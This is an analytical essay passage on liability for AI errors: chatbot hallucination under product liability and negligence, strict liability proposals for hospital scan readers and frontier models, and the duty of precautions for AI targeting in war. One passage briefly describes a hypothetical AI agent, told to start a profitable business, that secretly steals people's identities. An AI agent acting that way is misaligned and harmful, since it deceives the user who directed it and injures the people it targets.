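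Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot for the safe dose of a drug, the chatbot confidently gives a made-up figure, and the patient is injured. On Burton's reasoning, the chatbot's developer could not use the development-risk defence, because everyone in the industry knows that chatbots sometimes fabricate answers, and firms publish figures on how often they do. Arguing that it could not tell which answer would be false would not help the developer, since the same argument failed for the blood authorities.

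It also would not help the developer to say that researchers do not fully understand why models fabricate. Specialists knew that transfusions caused hepatitis before anyone had identified the virus, and that knowledge was enough to require precautions.

But the knowledge that rules out the defence can't be too general. If knowing that AI makes mistakes were enough, no AI developer could ever use the defence. The defect in Burton's case was infection with hepatitis C, not the general risk of harm from transfusions. Similarly, a developer can know that chatbots invent drug doses without knowing that a program will mistake a faint mark left by a new scanner for healthy tissue.

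A chatbot that invents a dose is less clearly defective. Each bag of blood was a separate product, but the same software produces all of a chatbot's answers, true and false. In Burton's terms the chatbot is probably a standard product, so whether it is defective depends on how much safety people are entitled to expect from chatbots of that kind. The developer may also argue that the dose is only information. Under the recitals of the 2024 directive, information is not a product, and in 2021 the European Court of Justice held that printing dangerously wrong instructions for a horseradish remedy did not make a newspaper defective. The patient would answer that her complaint is about the software that produced the dose.

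Warnings could also help the developer, because Burton accepted that a known risk may not make a product defective if the public fully understands and accepts it. Many chatbots display a notice that they make mistakes, whereas transfusion patients received no warning. But the doctor saw the notice, not the patient. If her doctor never told her about it, she is in much the same position as the people who received infected blood.

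Another provision, in Article 7 of the 2024 directive, may help patients whose hospitals use AI to catch errors. When a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, courts must consider its failure to do so. A program sold to find tumours that radiologists overlook seems to qualify. However, its failure is only one of the circumstances courts weigh, and few people expect any medical test to find every case.

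Some victims of fabricated answers have no claim under the directive, because it covers only death, injury, and damage to property or data. Someone who loses money because a chatbot invented a tax rule would need another kind of claim. In England, injured patients may have no claim under the Consumer Protection Act, because it generally doesn't cover standalone software. In *UKJT consultation*, CMS expects a current Law Commission review to address this.

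### Why a negligence claim may still fail

Knowing about a danger defeats the development-risk defence in product liability, but in negligence it only raises the question of what the defendant should have done about it. If no test of any kind had existed in 1988, the blood authorities would still have known that up to 3 per cent of their blood was infected. They could have prevented the infections only by supplying less blood, and more patients would then have died for lack of transfusions, so a patient who sued in negligence would have lost.

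The invented dose is different, because a doctor can look up the right one in a minute. If nobody did, a negligence claim against the hospital has a good chance of succeeding. But if the chatbot summarised 900 pages of a patient's records and invented an operation, somebody would have to read all 900 pages to find the mistake, and the hospital would then have little use for the summary. If summaries help patients overall and the hospital has taken the easier precautions, the claim will probably fail. CMS report that under English law, losses in such cases usually "lie where they fall" unless there was negligence or a promise to achieve a particular result.

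The patients whose tumours the hospital group still misses after every rereading that the Hand formula requires are in the same position.

### When a safer alternative exists

A defendant who claims that nothing safer was available invites the claimant to name something. American product liability law makes this a formal test. Under section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which the American Law Institute published in 1998, a product has a defective design if three things are true:

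- The product posed foreseeable risks of harm.
- A reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided them.
- Leaving out that alternative made the product not reasonably safe.

The word "foreseeable" makes the *Restatement*'s test consistent with *Feldman* rather than *Beshada*. The rest of the test resembles the Hand formula, because a court compares the alternative design's extra safety with its cost, any loss of usefulness and any new dangers. The alternative need not have been on sale. An expert may instead persuade the court, perhaps by citing a published standard, that the manufacturer could practically have adopted it.

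Section 2(b) applies to sellers, and American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. But a similar question arises in negligence when a hospital chooses a model. The hospital has a real choice, because leading models differ widely in how often they guess.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests them on factual questions in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and reports what it calls a hallucination rate for each. In late 2026, two of Google's Gemini 4 models had the lowest rate, 4 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51 per cent on an earlier set of questions, according to the firm's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

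Artificial Analysis calculates these rates by dividing the number of questions a model answered wrongly by the number it answered wrongly, answered partially or declined to answer. Because the calculation leaves out correct answers, the figures do not mean that 51 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's answers were false.

A comparison that Artificial Analysis made in September shows why the difference matters. GPT-6 Astra answered 63 per cent of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 51 per cent. Gemini 4 Argon answered 50 per cent correctly and had a rate of 15 per cent. Out of 100 questions, that works out roughly as follows:

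| | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 63 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 19 | 8 |
| Partial answers or none | 18 | 42 |

Choosing Argon would avoid 11 wrong answers but lose 13 correct ones. If a partial answer or none does neither good nor harm, Argon is the better choice when a wrong answer does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Wrong answers about drug doses surely exceed that threshold, because a doctor who gets no answer can look the dose up. When the system suggests possible causes of a rare illness, the extra correct answers might outweigh the extra wrong ones if a doctor checks each suggestion.

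A model can also have a low hallucination rate when it can answer very few questions correctly. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, judging by its name, has the third-lowest rate in the current results, 8 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best accuracy, 79 per cent, and the best net score, 67, which rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones. These figures imply about 12 wrong answers in 100, so it gave a wrong answer instead of declining on more than half of the questions it did not answer correctly.

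The test also leaves out much that a hospital needs to know. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) explains, the test measures whether a model recalls facts accurately and abstains when its knowledge runs out. It does not measure how much harm a wrong answer would do, or whether a doctor would notice it. A hospital may also let its chatbot look up answers in a medical database, which could change the results. Comparisons over time are unreliable too, because Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced many of the questions in October. Argon's rate fell from 15 per cent on the old questions to 4 per cent on the new ones, but this does not prove that the model improved.

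These results prove different things against different defendants. OpenAI could not have sold Google's model, but Google's results are evidence that a developer can build a capable model that seldom guesses. A claimant would still need an expert to explain how OpenAI could have made its own model more cautious and how many correct answers that change would have lost. Under Article 7(3) of the European Union's 2024 directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, even if the better one was already on the market.

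A hospital can switch only to a model it can obtain. When Artificial Analysis tested Argon in September, Google was offering it only to selected users, so most hospitals could not have bought it. For hospitals that could, price would have been a weak excuse for not switching. Argon cost $1.99 per task in the firm's overall index, against $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra, though it would cost $3.98 once an introductory discount ended.

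A better excuse for hospitals is that developers replace their models so quickly. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days, and no hospital could test a new model properly in that time. Suppose a new scan-reading program would prevent ten more misses a year, even after the targeted rereading, and so prevent harm worth 400,000 a year. If testing and installing it would cost the hospital group 150,000, switching is worthwhile if the group will use the program for more than four and a half months. A group can reasonably say that it used the best program it could if it compares the available programs once or twice a year, but not if it bought one in 2024 and never looked at another.

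## The view that deployers should pay for errors however careful they were

Even after the targeted rereading, the hospital group's AI will miss tumours in 30 patients a year. Negligence law does not compensate these patients, but under strict liability the group would have to pay them.

Strict liability would not prevent these misses, because rereading the other 90,000 scans would cost the group three times what it saved in compensation, and so it still would not reread them. But strict liability would shift the loss to the group from the 30 patients, who would otherwise lose 40,000 each. The group would pay 1,200,000, or 12 per scan, and could recover the money through its prices or its budget.

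### Why the group should bear the loss

An old argument for strict liability is that whoever profits from a risky machine should pay for the damage it does. Ramakrishnan quotes a version from *Powell v Fall* (1880), an English case in which sparks from a traction engine burned a farmer's hay. The judge added that if the profits would not cover the damage, the public is better off without the machine.

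The farmer gained nothing from the traction engine, whereas most of the group's patients gain from the AI. For them, strict liability would work like compulsory insurance bought with each scan. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), thinks liability matters most for people who have no dealings with the company that harms them, because dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere. But few patients know which program reads their scans or how often it misses tumours, so they can put little more pressure on the hospital than the farmer could put on the engine's owner.

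Strict liability would also spare patients from proving carelessness. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of a model bill by a group that campaigns on AI risks, argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only developers have the evidence about design and training. A patient suing the hospital group has a milder form of this problem, since the group holds the confidence scores and test results.

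She would still have to prove causation, which is harder for a missed tumour than for hay set alight by an engine's sparks, because the AI did not cause the cancer. A court would have to decide how good a reading she was entitled to. If she was entitled to a perfect one, the group would pay even for tumours that no radiologist or program could have seen.

A rule that applied only to AI could also leave patients worse off, as Abbott feared. Suppose that reading the scans with the AI, including the targeted rereading, costs the group 1,000,000 a year, and that having radiologists read them all would cost 2,000,000. If the group had to pay for every AI miss, using the AI would cost 2,200,000. Using radiologists who took reasonable care would still cost 2,000,000, because the group would owe nothing for their misses. The group would save 200,000 by giving up the AI, but 70 more patients would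 go undiagnosed. To avoid this, the rule would have to cover every missed tumour, whether the AI or a radiologist read the scan. Using only radiologists would then cost 6,000,000, so the group would keep the AI.

### Deciding how much to use a system

Another economic argument for strict liability concerns how often people do something risky rather than how carefully they do it. Ramakrishnan, who attributes the argument to Steven Shavell, illustrates it with a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles put more pedestrians at risk, but hardly any judge would let a jury find him negligent for choosing that route. If he had to pay for every accident, he would take the long route only when he valued the view more than the added risk.

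When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether he was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth making or whether he could have driven a lighter car. Weil expects them to be equally narrow with AI, asking whether a company used established safety techniques but not whether it should have built such a system at all.

Suppose the hospital group considers offering scans to 50,000 people with no symptoms. It would make 500,000 in profit. Early diagnosis would be worth another 200,000 to the few people who turned out to have tumours, beyond what they paid. But the AI would also produce false positives, leading to needless biopsies whose complications would do 900,000 of harm even if everyone took care. The scheme would do 200,000 more harm than good. If a court looked only at how carefully the group read each scan, the group would go ahead and keep its profit. Under strict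 liability it would lose 400,000, so it would drop the idea.

Ramakrishnan replies that negligence law can cover decisions of this kind. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found that the AI developers in the cases he looked at all argued that they had taken reasonable precautions, and that none argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

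His reply works well for one large decision, such as whether to release a model or start a screening scheme, because a claimant can ask the court to examine the whole decision. It works less well for many small ones. If a thousand doctors each order a few more scans than they should because the AI makes scanning cheap, no single order looks careless, and strict liability is the better way to make the doctors as a group take the harm from the extra scans into account.

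### Whether using AI is abnormally dangerous

American courts already impose strict liability for some dangerous activities. Weil's essay *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It* cites blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Under section 20 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and is not in common usage.

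The hospital group's known error rate would probably not be enough for claimants to meet this test, even though the 30 remaining misses are a foreseeable risk that care does not remove. The group leaves 3 patients in 10,000 undiagnosed, far fewer than its radiologists would if they worked alone. A court would be unlikely to call an activity abnormally dangerous when stopping it would put more people in danger.

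Henson (2024) argues in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* that AI does fit the category, partly because its creators admit they do not know what it can do. That reason supports strict liability more strongly for a developer releasing an unfamiliar model than for a hospital that has measured its program's errors.

The requirement that the activity be uncommon is a bigger obstacle, since organisations in almost every sector now use AI. Shavell has argued that the restriction to uncommon activities is a mistake. A common activity can do more total harm than a rare one, as driving does. But courts that follow section 20 have to apply the restriction, and Ramakrishnan expects even dangerous AI capabilities to become common as more developers acquire them.

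He adds that courts have generally imposed this kind of liability on people who use dangerous things, not on those who sell them. For example, a firm that sets off dynamite is liable for the harm it causes, but the dynamite's manufacturer is not. Existing law would therefore apply more easily to deployers than to developers, if any use of AI were dangerous enough. The main proposals for reform would instead apply this liability more readily to developers.

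### Proposals limited to catastrophes

The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* outlines Weil's plan, which combines strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters so large that no company could pay for them. He would therefore use punitive damages to "pull forward" that liability into smaller cases.

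Suppose a fault in a model causes an accident costing 10 million, and the same fault had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster costing 1 trillion. The expected cost of the disaster was 100 million. A court following Weil's approach could add about that much in punitive damages to the 10 million in ordinary damages. A missed tumour carries no such risk of disaster, so the hospital group would not pay punitive damages of this kind.

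Weil also helped to design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, to cover harm by an AI system for which nobody would otherwise be liable. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and it secretly steals people's identities. To recover damages from the developer, the victims would have to prove that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. The 30 patients would gain little from such a law, because missing a faint tumour is not a tort if a careful radiologist would have missed it too, and a hospital that knows its program's error rate can foresee the misses.

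The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill that any American state could adopt. It would declare the development and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, which would remove the problem of common usage. Developers would be strictly liable if a model caused any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
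- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months

The proposed threshold for a frontier developer is a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill excludes models built and used for a single task, such as most scan readers, and exempts deployers, though deployers and the developers of single-task models would remain liable under existing law. The hospital group's 30 patients would therefore get nothing under the bill.

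The result could be different if hospitals used a general-purpose frontier model to read scans, because the bill adds up deaths over 12 months. If a third of the missed patients died, ten hospital groups of this size would together have 100 deaths a year. With radiologists working alone, missed tumours would have led to about 333 deaths. The model would have prevented more than 200 deaths, yet its developer might be strictly liable for a catastrophe. A court could avoid this by holding that the cancer caused the deaths, but the bill doesn't require it to count the lives the model saved.

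Some legislators want to narrow liability instead. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois proposal, SB 3444, that would protect developers from some lawsuits over harms of a similar size if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. A developer that was merely careless could then escape liability for a disaster but would still have to pay for a smaller accident.

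### Benefits to others and misuse by others

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability takes no account of benefits to other people. This applies to the screening example if early diagnosis is worth 600,000 to patients instead of 200,000. The scheme would then do 200,000 more good than harm, but under strict liability the group would still lose 400,000, so it would abandon the scheme unless it could charge patients more.

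He points to vaccines, whose makers left the market or produced too little because they could be sued. According to research he cites, vaccine development flourished and prices partly stabilised after American legislation shielded manufacturers. This is good evidence that liability can suppress a useful product, but vaccines also protect people who never receive them. A scan mostly benefits the patient, so a private hospital can charge for more of its value. Weil answers that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, companies will have strong reasons to invest in it even if they must pay for the harm it causes.

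In two of Ramakrishnan's examples, someone misuses a model, and he thinks it implausible that a developer who did nothing wrong should pay. In one, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a digital wallet. In the other, a university carelessly retrains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives the wrong diagnosis. A general-purpose model also has so many possible uses that its developer could hardly foresee the risks or buy insurance against them.

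This reply is much stronger for developers than for deployers. The hospital group uses its AI for one task, on its own premises, with its own staff. It knows roughly how many errors to expect and what they cost, which is what an insurer needs to set a premium.

### When the damage exceeds what a firm owns

Strict liability may also fail to deter disasters that would bankrupt the company responsible. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth $5 billion whose model might do $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose one of three levels of safety measures, or take none. The table gives the expected costs in millions of dollars, assuming the developer can lose no more than its $5 billion.

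| Safety measures | Cost of measures | Chance of disaster | Firm's total cost under strict liability | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

The comprehensive measures are by far the best for everyone, but a developer facing strict liability would choose the basic ones. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives the developer a significant incentive to choose the advanced or comprehensive measures, because a careful developer can hope to pay nothing.

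His own figures support only part of this claim. The comprehensive measures would cost the developer 200 even if they guaranteed that it never paid damages, whereas the basic ones would cost it 60 even if a court were certain to find it negligent. It would never choose the comprehensive measures for financial reasons alone. It would choose the advanced measures, which would cost it 50, if a court would accept them as reasonable care. But the Hand formula requires the comprehensive measures, because they cost 150 more than the advanced ones and prevent 800 of expected harm. A court that applied the formula strictly would therefore give the developer no financial reason to go beyond the basic measures.

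Negligence is thus better than strict liability here only if courts are somewhat lenient, and neither rule is good enough without regulation or compulsory insurance. Ramakrishnan himself concludes that regulators need to check on developers before disasters happen. The problem hardly arises for the hospital group, since it can afford 1,200,000 a year.

### Evidence and causation

Negligence lawsuits can reveal useful facts, because the claimant has to find out what the company did. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and alleged that it had compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. Ramakrishnan accepts that strict liability would weaken the incentive to find such facts, but he does not think this justifies making victims prove more than they should have to. Claimants would still look for such facts to win punitive damages.

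He is more worried about companies that make harm hard to trace. If criminals use a model through the developer's service, the developer may have records of what they did, but if anyone can download the model, victims of a cyberattack may never prove which model the attackers used. Under either rule, the developer has a reason to prefer the release that is harder to trace, but under negligence a court can treat choosing a riskier release as a breach. The hospital group could similarly make claims harder to prove by deleting its confidence scores.

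Weil thinks the difficulty of proving causation is a reason to abandon the negligence standard. If a developer skipped a safety test, the claimant has to show that the test would have revealed the fault and that the developer would then have fixed it. She would not have to show this under strict liability.

Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the requirement when the carelessness is clear. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not turn back for a seaman who had fallen overboard and was last seen more than five hours earlier. The family could not show that a search would have saved him, but the court still made the shipowner pay full damages. English law has a narrower rule of this kind, "material contribution", which can help a claimant when several careless parties have contributed to a single injury. Mishcon de Reya report that, according to the Legal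 Statement, there is no reason in principle why claims about AI could not use it.

These rules would help a patient whose hospital reread nothing and kept poor records, but they cannot help the 30 patients, because courts relax the requirement to prove causation only after finding a breach.

### Letting an obvious malfunction count as evidence

Ramakrishnan would still make it easier to prove a breach. Under his malfunction doctrine, a claimant who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take her case to a jury without an expert witness or any other evidence of carelessness. The jury could find for either side. In a stronger version, the defendant would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

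Negligence law already has a similar rule, called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), for accidents that usually happen because somebody was careless. Ramakrishnan suggests several ways to define a malfunction: the model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate tort if a person did it, violates a clear expectation of safety, or acts against its developer's specific intentions. A chatbot would count as malfunctioning if it encouraged a user to kill himself, but not if it suggested a plausible diagnosis that was wrong.

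The doctrine would help few of the 30 patients, because the system is known to miss tumours even when hospitals use it carefully. Suppose eight hospital groups reread their low-confidence scans and miss 30 tumours each, while two careless groups reread nothing and miss 50 each. Of the 340 misses, 100 happen at the careless groups, and proper care would have prevented only 40 of those, so a missed tumour is weak evidence of negligence.

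An obvious miss is stronger evidence of carelessness. If eight careful groups each overlook one large, unmistakable tumour a year and two careless groups each overlook ten, then 20 of the 28 misses happen at the careless groups. A jury could reasonably infer carelessness from such an error, and a careful group could rebut the inference with records of what it reread. Courts would need to ask how glaring the error was, because a rule that treated every wrong output as a malfunction would bring back most of strict liability.

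### A duty that the hospital cannot hand over

English law may already give some patients more protection than negligence does. According to the Legal Statement, an employer can be liable for an employee who misuses AI, but not for the AI itself, because the AI is not a legal person. But the law firm Mills & Reeve points out that the final version, unlike the consultation draft, also discusses non-delegable duties, like the one a hospital owes its patients. Employers also have a non-delegable duty to provide their staff with a safe system of work.

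Mishcon de Reya summarise the Taskforce's conclusion broadly, saying that a hospital is likely to be liable if an AI causes harm the hospital had a duty to prevent, even if it was not negligent in allowing the AI's use. On that reading, the 30 patients might win.

The Taskforce's example of a hospital that bought a faulty diagnostic tool is narrower, because the developer was at fault. The example fits the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), about a girl who suffered brain damage in a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The court held that the education authority had a duty to ensure that the people it used took reasonable care. It did not make the authority liable for accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented.

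If courts apply *Woodland* to AI, the hospital group will be liable when its supplier was careless, even if its own managers were not. It will owe nothing for the 30 misses if the supplier built and tested the program properly. Under the broader reading, it would have to pay for all 30, with no careless supplier to contribute, but would still owe nothing for tumours that careful radiologists missed. English courts would then be giving hospitals the same reason to avoid AI as a strict liability statute that covered only machines.

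## The duty in war to take every feasible precaution

Three rules in the law of armed conflict protect civilians from attack. They limit what an army may do, whereas negligence and strict liability determine who pays after an error. Distinction requires an army to aim only at military objectives, such as enemy fighters, bases and weapons. Proportionality forbids an attack on a military objective if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires an army to take practical steps to avoid harming civilians, even when the other two rules would allow the attack.

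An AI system that identifies enemy fighters will sometimes misidentify a civilian as one, and an army that has tested the system knows roughly how often. The rule of precautions governs what the army must do about those errors before it attacks.

### What Article 57 requires

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out the duty. Its first paragraph requires "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, argues that this paragraph creates a duty of its own, though some lawyers treat it as a statement of aims. He reasons that the later paragraphs cover only attacks, while "military operations" also include troop movements and other activities before combat. On that reading, an army might have to take care when it compiles a list of suspected fighters,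 months before it attacks any of them. According to *Principle of precautions*, a guide from CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre linked to NATO, the duty concerns conduct, and an army must take more care as the risk to civilians rises.

The second paragraph requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. Quéguiner explains that an army need not own sophisticated equipment, but must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to it. If in doubt, it must get more information before attacking. If time passes between the decision and the attack, it must check that nothing has changed, so it cannot simply rely in June on a target list that its software produced in January.

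Quéguiner criticises American attacks on Iraqi leaders in 2003 because US forces reportedly had good evidence that some senior figure was in a building but did not know for certain who it was. They had located leaders partly by intercepting satellite phones, and a phone may have changed hands. Quéguiner thinks an army aiming at a particular person needs to know that person's name and function.

The planners must also take all feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack, to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians. For example, they might use a smaller bomb or wait until a street is empty. One commentary reduced this duty to bombing accurately in densely populated areas, a reading Quéguiner considers much too narrow.

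Other parts of Article 57 require an army to call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian, and to warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit. If several targets would give a similar military advantage, the army must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Quéguiner gives the example of an army that can cut telephone lines far from any town instead of bombing the exchange.

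The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but the core of Article 57 still binds them as customary international law. This law comes from what states do in the belief that they are legally obliged to, so it is binding, unlike an industry's customs. *Precautions in Attack* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012), a chapter of the Red Cross's study of customary law, includes a rule that requires both constant care and all feasible precautions.

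### What "feasible" means

The protocol does not define "feasible". It is usually defined as what is "practicable or practically possible", taking into account all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. A later treaty on landmines and booby-traps, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons' *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), contains this definition. It also lists some of the relevant circumstances: the effect of the mines on local people, possible protection such as fences and signs, the alternatives to using mines, and the military need for a minefield.

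Many states adopted the same definition when they joined Additional Protocol I. The United Kingdom's version appears in *The Geneva Conventions Act (First Protocol) Order 1998* (1998) and Italy's in *Italian Statements* (2010). Canada, Germany and France use almost identical words, according to a collection of declarations published by the World Intellectual Property Organization. Belgium's declaration counts military considerations as much as humanitarian ones. Algeria's refers to the information and means available at the time, which makes it clearer that a poorly equipped army need not do what a rich one can.

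Quéguiner recounts that when Britain signed the protocol, it mentioned circumstances relevant to the success of military operations, which seemed to let armies put their own interests first. Britain added humanitarian considerations when it ratified the protocol two decades later.

The definition specifies what an army must consider but not how much weight to give it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) acknowledges in its online casebook that states still disagree about which precautions are feasible, and notes that this may depend on how important and urgent it is to destroy the target. For example, an army that has watched a weapons store for a month can do more checking than a patrol under fire.

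Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers a precaution feasible if its humanitarian benefits outweigh its military disadvantages, such as delay, danger to the army's own troops, or the escape of enemy fighters. He contrasts this test with the ban on deliberately attacking civilian property, which an army must obey whatever the military disadvantage. The test resembles the Hand formula, but he adds that the benefits and disadvantages need not balance in the way that proportionality requires, so he does not settle whether "feasible" demands more than reasonable care.

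### The commander's information

The law of armed conflict has its own version of the reasonable person, the reasonable military commander. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) used this standard when it reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia. The committee thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would put different values on military advantage and civilian lives. It suggested using a reasonable commander's values, and expected such commanders to agree in many cases that the harm to civilians was clearly disproportionate.

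A court must judge the commander on what was known at the time. Germany's and Canada's declarations both rule out using information that came to light later. But the declarations differ on what a commander should have known. Britain and Canada refer to information "reasonably available" at the time, while Austria refers to information "actually available". Suppose an army could have measured its AI system's error rate in a week but never did. A lawyer could argue that the error rate was "reasonably available", but it would be harder to argue that it was "actually available", because the figure did not exist.

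But the Austrian wording should not protect an army that chooses not to measure how often its AI system is wrong, because the duty to verify covers gathering information as well as using it. The ICTY committee wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence about targets. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* adds that a reasonable decision depends on a fair evaluation of the data and methods behind an intelligence assessment, including its uncertainties and other possible explanations. A commander who receives a name from an AI system but has no idea how often the system is wrong cannot make that evaluation.

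### The embassy in Belgrade

Late on 7 May 1999, NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people and injuring about fifteen. NATO meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav agency that bought military supplies. According to the ICTY committee, an American intelligence officer had the agency's street address and tried to find the building using three maps, but none showed the agency or the embassy's current location. The officer estimated the building's position with methods meant for navigating on land, which are too imprecise for aiming bombs.

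Several later checks failed to catch the mistake. The databases of protected sites had the wrong location for the embassy. Reviewers compared the target's coordinates with information an analyst had entered based on the same error, so the two agreed. Nobody consulted anyone who might have recognised the building. Shortly before the attack, an intelligence officer began to suspect the location was wrong, but the warning did not reach the senior managers who could have stopped the attack.

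The United States apologised, paid China $28 million for the damage and gave $4.5 million to the families of those killed or injured. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers. The committee found that the embassy was clearly a civilian building but advised against a criminal investigation. It held that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target, and that it would be inappropriate to blame senior leaders for wrong information from another agency.

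That advice does not mean that the United States had taken every feasible precaution. The committee was considering crimes, which require intention or recklessness, not just negligence. It worked mainly from public documents and interviewed nobody who had run the campaign, and NATO gave only general answers when the prosecutor's office asked about specific incidents. Quéguiner distinguishes a person's criminal guilt from a state's responsibility under international law. In his view, a state is responsible for a negligent attack but not for a mistake it makes after taking all feasible precautions. Asking someone who knew the neighbourhood would have taken little effort, so the attack looks more like negligence than that kind of mistake.

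The committee also wrote that if precautions work "in a very high percentage of cases", a few failures do not necessarily make them inadequate. It was discussing a campaign of 10,484 strike sorties in which about 500 civilians died. An army could use this reasoning to defend an AI system with a low error rate. Quéguiner replies that a court should still examine each incident, and that an army whose precautions have failed must change them. The duty to change them is particularly important for software, because the same flaw can produce the same mistake every time.

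### Choosing how to find targets

*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) lists reports that Israel, Ukraine, Russia and the United States have used decision support systems in recent conflicts. Because these systems only recommend targets, much of the legal debate has concerned the person who approves each target. Wolf looks instead at the choices an army makes before a recommendation reaches that person.

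An army first decides which kinds of people it may lawfully attack, such as active members of an armed group. It then chooses a method for finding them and the features that will identify them. The software flags people with those features, a human operator confirms or rejects each name, and the army locates the person. Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers all of these steps. Otherwise an army could meet the duty by carefully confirming that a factory was a lawful target, even if it then sent its pilots so high that they bombed a similar one next door.

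Going back to analysts working without AI is a possible precaution if they mistake fewer civilians for fighters, even if they are slower. Whether it is feasible depends on how many civilians it would save and how many fighters the army would fail to find. Wolf sees no reason to assume that analysts are always more accurate, so the army has to compare them with the system.

The comparison requires care. In Wolf's worked examples, the "rate of false positives" is the share of flagged people who are not targets, but statisticians usually use the term for the share of non-targets whom the system flags. Suppose a region has 2,000,000 residents, of whom 20,000 are fighters, and the system flags 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 are civilians. The error rate is 10 per cent in Wolf's sense but about 0.05 per cent in the usual sense. A developer could truthfully advertise the smaller figure, even though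 a commander who attacked everyone on the list would be attacking a civilian one time in ten.

### Choosing the features

Some features by themselves make a person a lawful target. If the law allows an army to attack people who are carrying munitions for an armed group, a system could look for people doing that. Other features are only evidence that a person is a lawful target. A uniform, for example, is good evidence that its wearer belongs to the enemy's forces, but it does not itself make the wearer a lawful target. When fighters wear no uniform, an army may have to rely on weaker evidence, such as how often someone changes phones.

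Weak clues can be stronger in combination. Wolf imagines ten clues that together give a 90 per cent probability that a person is a fighter. With nine, the probability might be 80 or 75 per cent, depending on which clue is missing, and with eight it might be 70. If an armed group has almost no women, learning that a suspect is a woman might, by that fact alone, reduce the probability to 0.1 per cent.

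The clues can mislead if the army moves the system to a new region. If most fighters in the training data belong to one ethnic group and most civilians to another, the system may learn to treat ethnicity as a clue. If it does, it will flag too many civilians as fighters in a region where both belong to the same group. An army that knows only the error rate from the first region does not know the error rate in the new one.

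Wolf's first precaution is therefore to measure how often a given set of features is wrong. Once an army knows this, it can work out what an improvement would be worth. He compares two systems whose errors could be halved by a more complex calculation that takes longer and needs more computing power. If 1,000 people are flagged in each case, the results are:

| | Wrong about two in ten | Wrong about one in a hundred |
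|---|---|---|
| Civilians flagged now | 200 | 10 |
| Civilians flagged after halving the errors | 100 | 5 |
| Civilians spared | 100 | 5 |

The same delay could be worth accepting for the first system but not for the second. But the number of people flagged matters as much as the error rate. If the more accurate system flags 20,000 people, it also wrongly flags 200 civilians, and halving its errors would spare 100 of them. An army that uses an accurate system to attack many more people may therefore have to take precautions that would not have been feasible on a smaller scale.

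Dorsey warns that AI tools may reduce judgements about proportionality to numerical calculations and push legal and ethical reasoning aside. Her concern is most persuasive when software estimates how many civilian deaths an attack would justify, since no measurement can settle that. It is less persuasive for verification, because whether a flagged man is a fighter is a question of fact, and ignoring the error rate would not improve a commander's judgement.

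### Setting the threshold

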